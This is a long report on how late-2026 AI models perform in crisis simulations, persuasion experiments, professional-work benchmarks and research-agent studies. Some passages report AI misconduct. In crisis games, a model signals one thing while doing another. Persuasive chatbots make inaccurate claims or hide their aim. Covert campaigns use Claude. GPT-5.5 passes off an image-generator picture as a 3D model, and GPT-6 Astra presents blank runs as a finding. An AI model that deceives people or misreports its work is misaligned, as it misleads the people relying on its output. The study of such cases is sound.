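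The design may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Every game had a winner, and no real people were harmed if a city was destroyed. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini's talk of using its unpredictable reputation may partly have been role-play. Asking for a separate signal and action also suggested that the two might differ. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change in GPT-5.2.

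No humans played these games, so the results don't show whether the models are better strategists than generals or diplomats. For a comparison with experts, Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed, and didn't account for differences between opponents. Those models are now very old, and their greater aggression doesn't show that they were worse than the experts at achieving their goals.

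### From games to politics and business

Skill can take a long time to show even in games, which give quick and plentiful feedback. In the poker test, the margin of error on GPT-5.3's result after 5,000 hands was 3 big blinds per 100 hands, and would have been about 9 without the adjustment for luck. Without that adjustment, a professional with a true advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would need to play roughly 65,000 hands before the advantage was twice the margin of error. Foreign ministers and chief executives make far fewer major decisions, and the results of each may take years to appear. A developer would therefore struggle to train a model on such decisions, or to prove that it made them well. Human strategists also get little feedback on these decisions, so their experience may be a weaker advantage than it appears.

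The rules in real situations are also open-ended. Payne's models chose from 30 options he had written, whereas a government in a crisis can invent a new one, bring in another country or change what the dispute is about. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence that models can work out rules they haven't been told, but its games have a definite solution. Other researchers use simulated shops and trading accounts, which are closer to real business because they add customers, prices and money.

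None of these experiments pitted a late-2026 model against experienced diplomats, military commanders or professional negotiators. Such opponents would also learn. If someone uses a public model to negotiate, the other side can rent the same model and rehearse against it thousands of times before the meeting. A fixed habit, such as re-raising only with the best hands, would then do much more harm than it did against GTO Wizard's program, which never looked for such habits.

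## Experiments on persuasion

The games and crisis simulations mostly set models against each other, but persuasion experiments test models on people, and some compare the models directly with human experts. By late 2026, there was strong evidence that in a typed conversation, a chatbot can change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders can, but little evidence that anyone had gained much real influence this way.

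### How to read an effect

In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to talk with a model, talk with a human persuader or have a neutral conversation about something else. Afterward, participants rate their agreement again. The neutral group shows how ratings would have changed without persuasion. If average agreement ends at 63 in the AI group and 50 in the neutral group, the effect is 13 percentage points.

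An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points or that one person in five moved by 65, so it is not the same as 13% of people changing their minds. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, one percentage point means that one more person in every hundred acted. When participants decide how much of a £1 bonus to give away, one point means an extra penny per person on average.

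Two early experiments shaped the field. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still detectable two months later. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents when it had some personal data about the person it was debating. That result strengthened a common fear that AI would persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person.

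### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal information makes AI more persuasive, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Science* published the study later that year. Giving the models personal information made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

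Model size mattered somewhat more, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one further. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A company's restrictions on its largest models would therefore do little to stop other people from using persuasive AI. The same method added less than a point to frontier models.

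The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

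Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the later GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones that support its case. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate.

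### Contests with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policies. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

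The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best. They earned £30 an hour, plus a bonus of about £8.50 per conversation that depended on how they did relative to the AI, and the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and competed for similar prizes. They had typically held around 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The selected laypeople were among the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

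| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

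The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain any of them. The AI led on all ten policies. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group.

No individual beat the AI's average by more than luck would explain. But each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so one exceptional persuader would have been hard to identify. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Debaters train mainly to convince judges, and canvassers presumably do most of their work aloud. Still, the AI beat some of the world's best debaters on policies they had picked, which is close to superhuman performance at this task.

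### Where the lead narrowed

The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap between the debaters and the AI. First, they gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

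Second, the researchers made the AI write messages of roughly the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. Normally, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say. At normal speed, it wrote about seven times as many words per conversation as a coached debater. When slowed down, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. If each claim added 0.3 points, as the earlier study estimated, making 25 fewer claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, so each additional claim probably adds less than the one before.

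A chatbot's speed is a real advantage in text, since a campaign has no reason to slow it down. But the experiment's rules may have exaggerated that advantage. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so the debaters could not paste in prewritten arguments, which a human campaigner could do. People also speak much faster than they type, so the chatbot's advantage might be smaller on the telephone.

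The listeners were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when few of the persuader's claims were false as when many were. An unscrupulous campaign would therefore face little penalty for inaccuracy, at least within a single conversation.

### Signatures and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could get people to act, which is often the purpose of changing their opinions. The models asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, and a signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

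The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but mainly won signatures from people who already agreed.

In the last of the four contests with experts, the AI was also better at changing what people did. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

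The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable. The money was also a bonus that participants had just received. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account would be much harder.

### How long the effects last

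In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the contests with experts rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

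An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is impressive for one 14-minute chat. It also suggests that somebody seeking lasting influence would need to talk to people repeatedly, or shortly before they vote or buy. These experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or start to annoy people.

### Getting people to listen

Nearly all of these participants were paid volunteers, whereas a real campaign must first get people to reply. The participants did show some interest of their own. In the 2025 study they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation had seven.

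In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as persuasive on policy issues as videos of human advocates and campaign advertisements. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. But a traditional campaign could reach far more people, because it is easier to show somebody an advertisement than to start a conversation. The models are old, so the estimates are better evidence of how hard it is to find an audience than of how well frontier models can persuade one.

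AI systems that text voters may get few replies. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters the group had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000, or under 1%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If the assistant had won over one in ten of those who responded, it would have gained about 1,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. Taylor won easily, and nobody reported comparing the votes of people who received the texts with those of similar people who did not. According to the company behind it, the assistant relied only on the group's material, unlike ChatGPT, so it may have been much less capable than a frontier model.

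The best experiments on voting took place during real campaigns, but with recruited participants. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements from earlier elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, and that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The American shifts were much smaller than the 13 points typical of the British policy experiments, perhaps because most American voters already had firm views about Harris and Trump.

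Chen and colleagues found no advantage for chatbots over advertisements when they tested both on the same policy issues. The fourfold figure compares the chatbots with advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, and it concerns presidential candidates, about whom voters had already heard a great deal. These differences may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

### Rivals and warning labels

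In all of these experiments, each participant heard only one side. In a real election, the other side would argue back and could use the same models. The American chatbots moved people in both directions, so two equally persuasive ones talking to the same voters might largely cancel each other out. The advantage would then go to whoever reached more people or had the better model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could also go to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

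Telling people that they are talking with an AI appears to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Agreement rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group recognised that they were talking with a chatbot, so the label added almost no information. But Chen and colleagues had some chatbots claim to be human, and that made no difference either.

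Revealing what the chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their agreement rose by only 6.3 points, and they thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. A law requiring such disclosure might therefore weaken legitimate campaigns considerably but not covert ones, which would ignore it.

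These results also show no sign of the rapid growth seen in coding. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o in the 2025 study had an effect of 11.8 points, and the models in the contests with experts averaged about 13. GPT-5.6 Terra's effect was 12.6 points, but its experiment had no neutral comparison group and used issues chosen because people had been easy to persuade on them. These differences in design are large enough to hide some progress, and none of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra or later models. But there may also be a limit to how much one conversation can change people's views, however capable the speaker.

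### Covert campaigns

Covert operations are the best evidence of how people use these models on audiences who are not paid to take part. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A French advertising agency used it to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X then promoted them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible response from real people. The operations that reached the largest real audiences supplied established outlets that already had those audiences before the AI was used, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcasts pro-Russian material.

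Anthropic knows only about the operations it detected on its own models, and it shut some of them down before they had time to build a following. More successful campaigns may have escaped notice. Even so, these cases, like the results from Wisconsin, suggest that AI makes political text very easy to produce but does much less to attract readers.

Most of these operations also published articles and posts, which are less persuasive than conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. One exception was an operation that copied a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Another involved fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. In both, the operators could exploit a relationship that the target believed was real, so experiments between strangers may understate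 how persuasive AI can be in such cases.

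## Professional work graded by experts

Paid work usually produces something, such as a legal memo, a floor plan or an advertisement, that someone has to judge good enough or not. By late 2026, frontier models could often produce documents that professionals rated as highly as a colleague's, but they still failed most larger projects when the test was whether a paying client would accept the work.

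Scores on tests of paid work range from under 1% to over 85%, largely because the tests differ in design. Designers can collect jobs that people have already done or commission new ones that current models do poorly on. They can provide every relevant file or leave the model to work out what matters. The grader can be a person or a program. Passing can mean matching a professional in a side-by-side comparison, satisfying a client or meeting some share of a checklist.

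### Documents compared with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their past work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable that took a professional about seven hours on average to produce. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's deliverable with the professional's, without being told which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

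OpenAI published 220 of these tasks and scored models on them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at launch, with 47.6%. It was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating accurately. Graders spent over an hour on each comparison, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Their disagreement affects the overall score less, because that score averages nine comparisons on each task. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

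Some of the losses were easy to avoid. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Telling the model to check its work and look at the finished pages eliminated the squares and raised its score by 5 points.

A model can be useful even if it loses more than half of the comparisons. Suppose a professional spends an hour checking the model's version, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole job in seven hours. At a success rate of 47.6%, the average time is 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours, about a third less than doing every job unaided. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled several workflows like this and found potential savings, but only a field study can show whether people achieve them.

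GDPval's main weakness is that each request contains all the necessary context. At work, finding out what a client or manager wants can take much of the effort, and the models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people or using a company's own software. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a test that covers banking, consulting and law. APEX-Agents is more realistic in one respect, because it gives the model a simulated workplace with many irrelevant files.

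Mercor, a company that sells training and evaluation data to AI developers, has published scores for models from mid-2026. It tested them on OpenAI's public tasks and on its own extended version, which uses held-out tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
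| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

Harder tasks could explain why every model did worse on Mercor's version, but they don't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first. A likely reason is that the other models had benefited more from the public tasks, which have been online since 2025. According to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), GDPval and its offshoots were still the general-purpose tests that developers most often reported when launching a model, so developers had a reason to prepare for them.

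Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer enough. It also doesn't say on its leaderboard whether experts or a program graded the work, so its scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's 47.6%. The models have probably improved a great deal since 2025, but the rise from 48% to 86% is an unreliable measure of how much.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can complete a whole freelance project. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed and agreed to sell to the researchers. Many involve 3D models, architecture, video, audio or graphic design. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

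The agent receives the client's brief and input files. Evaluators then compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each deliverable by majority vote. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports a total of 40 evaluators.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables and missing parts in 36%. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next.

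In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (equivalent to 38 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. These results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later.

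Better harnesses probably account for some of the increase. The July agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because its tokens cost more.

Even the best deliverables often had obvious flaws. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked carelessly made. In another, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

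A grader has to open the 3D file to notice that kind of fake. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those from human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators. It is useful for comparing models because it ranked them in roughly the right order, but it greatly overstated how much work they could do. Mercor's scores could also be too high if it used a program to grade its tasks.

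Human evaluators are more reliable, though perhaps less so than their reported agreement of 94.4% suggests. Because nearly every deliverable fails, evaluators would often agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time. The researchers checked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, which guards against scores that are too high but not too low.

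The researchers excluded jobs that require teamwork or conversations with the client, which would probably have been hard for agents. But agents are good at programming, and the researchers also excluded back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. The automation rate therefore doesn't estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do.

Models succeeded about as often on projects that took people longer, or slightly more often, whereas on METR's software tasks they succeeded less often as the tasks got longer. Models may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on code is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do.

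### Professional tasks marked by scripts

Some researchers avoid human grading by looking for professional tasks that a program can mark. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, mostly based on projects that had taken experts days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual machine with professional software installed and has up to five hours. Scripts then compare its files with a hidden reference. For a minority of tasks, such as those with video, a language model helps mark the work by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

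In many tasks, the agent scores zero unless it meets one condition. For example, it gets zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurate the finished surface would be. The published results include both the average score and the pass rate, which counts only tasks with full credit.

Because a script marks the work, the test can include only tasks whose results can be compared with a correct answer. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a script can check the map and the characters, but would reject an open request to design a role-playing game with monsters. This makes the results more objective, but the tasks require much less judgement about what to make.

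In June 2026, the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed none of the 38 hardest. The researchers attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software an expert would choose.

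Later leaderboards show considerable progress, but a change of tasks makes it look larger than it was:

| Model | Earlier tasks: full passes | Earlier tasks: average score | New tasks: full passes | New tasks: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The earlier results come from *Agents' Last Exam* and the new ones from *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, both by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points higher on the new task set, which seems to be easier for models. The rise from 24% to 38% on the earlier tasks is a better estimate of progress since June than the rise from 24% to 46%.

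SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, launched the GDPx benchmark with 14 data companies on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields in which the firm expects AI to be most valuable, including chip design, trading and law, and deliberately leaves out others, such as insurance and government. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law.

The low scores partly reflect the designers' choice of difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues discuss how hard it is to write tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time, and a test built to meet that target will produce low scores however much ordinary work the models can do. On Snorkel AI's own tests, Gemini 4 Argon passed 46.0% of legal tasks, and the best model passed 25.1% of financial tasks. A zero on GDPx therefore means that models fail at some very difficult legal and financial work, but they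 may still be useful to lawyers and bankers.

Safety filters also lowered some models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking without those fields.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do the jobs of its own staff. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave agents several of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). Epoch then expanded the idea into the Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises these reports.

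The tasks include data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find context and use tools much as an employee would, and Epoch marks their work against a rubric based on what it expects from staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for changes.

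One of the failures came from a pilot experiment, a small trial that researchers run before a full study. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, but it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the blank answers, raised the limit and run the experiment again. Astra instead presented the blank answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

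Such a mistake can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly if it always had room to finish. If 22% of its runs end early and count as wrong, its score falls to about 62%. The study could still earn many of the points on a rubric for working code and a clear report, but readers would have to inspect the raw results to discover that its conclusion was false.

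Astra's mistake resembles those in the shadow evaluations of AI research, where agents ran hundreds of experiments but drew poor conclusions from them. Models also had trouble learning Epoch's style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced one that was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

The 65% average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay near 65% while AI does a growing share of the job. Epoch is also a small AI research organisation, so its tasks are not typical of office work.

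### How one model can score 79% and 16%

Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public GDPval tasks and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on the GDPval tasks (84.5%) but lower on the Remote Labor Index (8.3%). The two tests define success differently, so these results are consistent.

| Test | Source of tasks | Context | Grader | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
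| GDPval | Professionals' past work | All in the request and files | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as a professional's version |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | Client's brief and input files | Trained evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's version, and acceptable to a client |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly experts' past projects | Instructions, files and software | Mostly scripts | Full credit, with partial credit reported separately |
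| Epoch Automation Reports | Staff's regular work | Partly left for the model to find | Epoch's standards for staff | Every item on the rubric |

An expert grading GDPval can prefer a model's report that contains a mistake if the professional's report contains a worse one. But a client who has ordered a 3D model and several images needs all of them to be usable. If a project had eight parts and a model had an independent 78.6% chance of getting each one right, it would get all eight right in about 15% of projects (0.786^8), which is very close to Fable 5's actual result.

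This calculation can't be the whole explanation, though, because with an 84.5% chance of completing each part, Opus 4.8 would complete 26% of such projects, and it completed only 8.3%. The kind of work must matter too. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, whereas many RLI projects require the model to judge how something looks or sounds. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Fable 5 on GDPval but lower on Mercor's version, so familiarity with the public tasks may also have raised Opus 4.8's GDPval score more than Fable 5's.

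Partial credit can make an average score much higher than the share of tasks fully passed, even on the same tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. In an Epoch evaluation, the average score was 65%, but none of the work was acceptable.

None of these percentages measures AI ability as a share of human ability. Even a skilled professional would probably score below 100% on the Remote Labor Index, because a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce worse work than the first.

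The acceptance rate is the more useful number for someone who wants to earn money with an agent, but failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150/0.158), while the average project paid a freelancer $633. Opus 4.8, with its $50 budget, would cost about $600 per accepted project. Actual spending may have been well below those limits, but these figures exclude the time a person would need to pick out the good deliverables. An agent's owner could do much better by taking only the kinds of work that models already did well in 2025, such as sound editing, logos and interactive charts.

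## Laboratory and data science done by AI agents

By late 2026, AI agents could do much of the reading, data analysis and choosing of ideas in a research project. People still set the questions and did most of the physical work, including the experiments needed to test claims about cells or chemicals, though in at least one laboratory a model also directed the robots.

An experimental project has roughly seven steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, bench work (the physical work in the laboratory), analysis, writing, and acceptance by other scientists. Developers call a system an "AI scientist" if it does any several of these steps. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in scientific discovery, notes that human experts still oversee the best-known systems.

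### New uses for existing drugs

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on the company's Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rewrite the better ones. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), it suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and laboratory tests on cells supported the suggestions. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that Google's team also tried using Co-Scientist to find new drug targets and to explain how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

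In the resistance test, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist a question that they had already answered in the laboratory but not published. Within two days, its top suggestion matched their answer. However, they had also given it one of their earlier papers, which contained part of the idea.

*Robin* (2025) describes a system that also analyses the results. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built it from several agents. Given only the name of a disease, they read the literature, choose drugs to test and suggest experiments. People do the bench work, then an agent called Finch analyses the raw data and Robin proposes what to try next. According to *FlowSearch* (2025), Robin completed studies of ten diseases in about ten weeks. Its best-known suggestion was to use ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight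 loss in old age. In laboratory tests, the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris. People finished the manuscript describing this work.

Both systems generate far more hypotheses than a laboratory could test, so they hold tournaments to rank them. Robin's judge, a language model, compares two hypotheses at a time, and the Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into scores. If hypothesis i has score s_i, the probability that the judge prefers it to hypothesis j is:

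e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A hypothesis that scores 1.1 above another should win about three out of four comparisons between them. But the score measures only what the judge prefers, so if the judge has poor taste, the ranking can be precise and still favor bad ideas.

The laboratory results therefore matter much more than the rankings. They are encouraging, but the developers and their partners produced them, and many drugs that work on cells fail in patients. The effect on cells would be more certain if an independent laboratory reproduced it, but only a clinical trial could show that the drug helps patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an idea worth testing for a broader discovery.

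### Research without a laboratory

Kosmos, the successor to Robin, avoids bench work by using existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. An average run involved about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Collaborating scientists estimated that a long run was equivalent to six months of their own work.

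Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but 57.9% for those that interpreted or combined findings. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the same weakness. Errors also reduce the time saved, because somebody has to find them. If a conclusion depended on ten statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being accurate, all ten would be accurate about 10% of the time.

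Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three matched findings in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not looked up during its run. These matches are useful evidence that it can reach correct results, though the preprints may have been in the underlying models' training data. The other four discoveries were new, so they need a separate check.

Errors can also enter before the analysis begins. Luebbert and her team asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave the agents a program that retrieves the sequences the same way every time. The agents mainly lacked a suitable tool, which is much easier to fix than poor judgement.

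Machine-learning research can be done without a physical laboratory, so agents can carry out nearly every step. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates an idea from a code template and a search of the literature, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tried the first version in early 2025, coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments. Later that year, Sakana submitted three papers by a newer version to a workshop at a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

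Zochi, a similar system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted by ACL, a major conference on language technology, in 2025. People intervened before large computations and polished the figures, citations and formatting. ACL has a higher standard for acceptance than a workshop, but a company can choose its most promising project to submit. The shadow evaluations did not allow that choice, which may explain why newer models got worse reviews there.

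### A laboratory run by GPT-5

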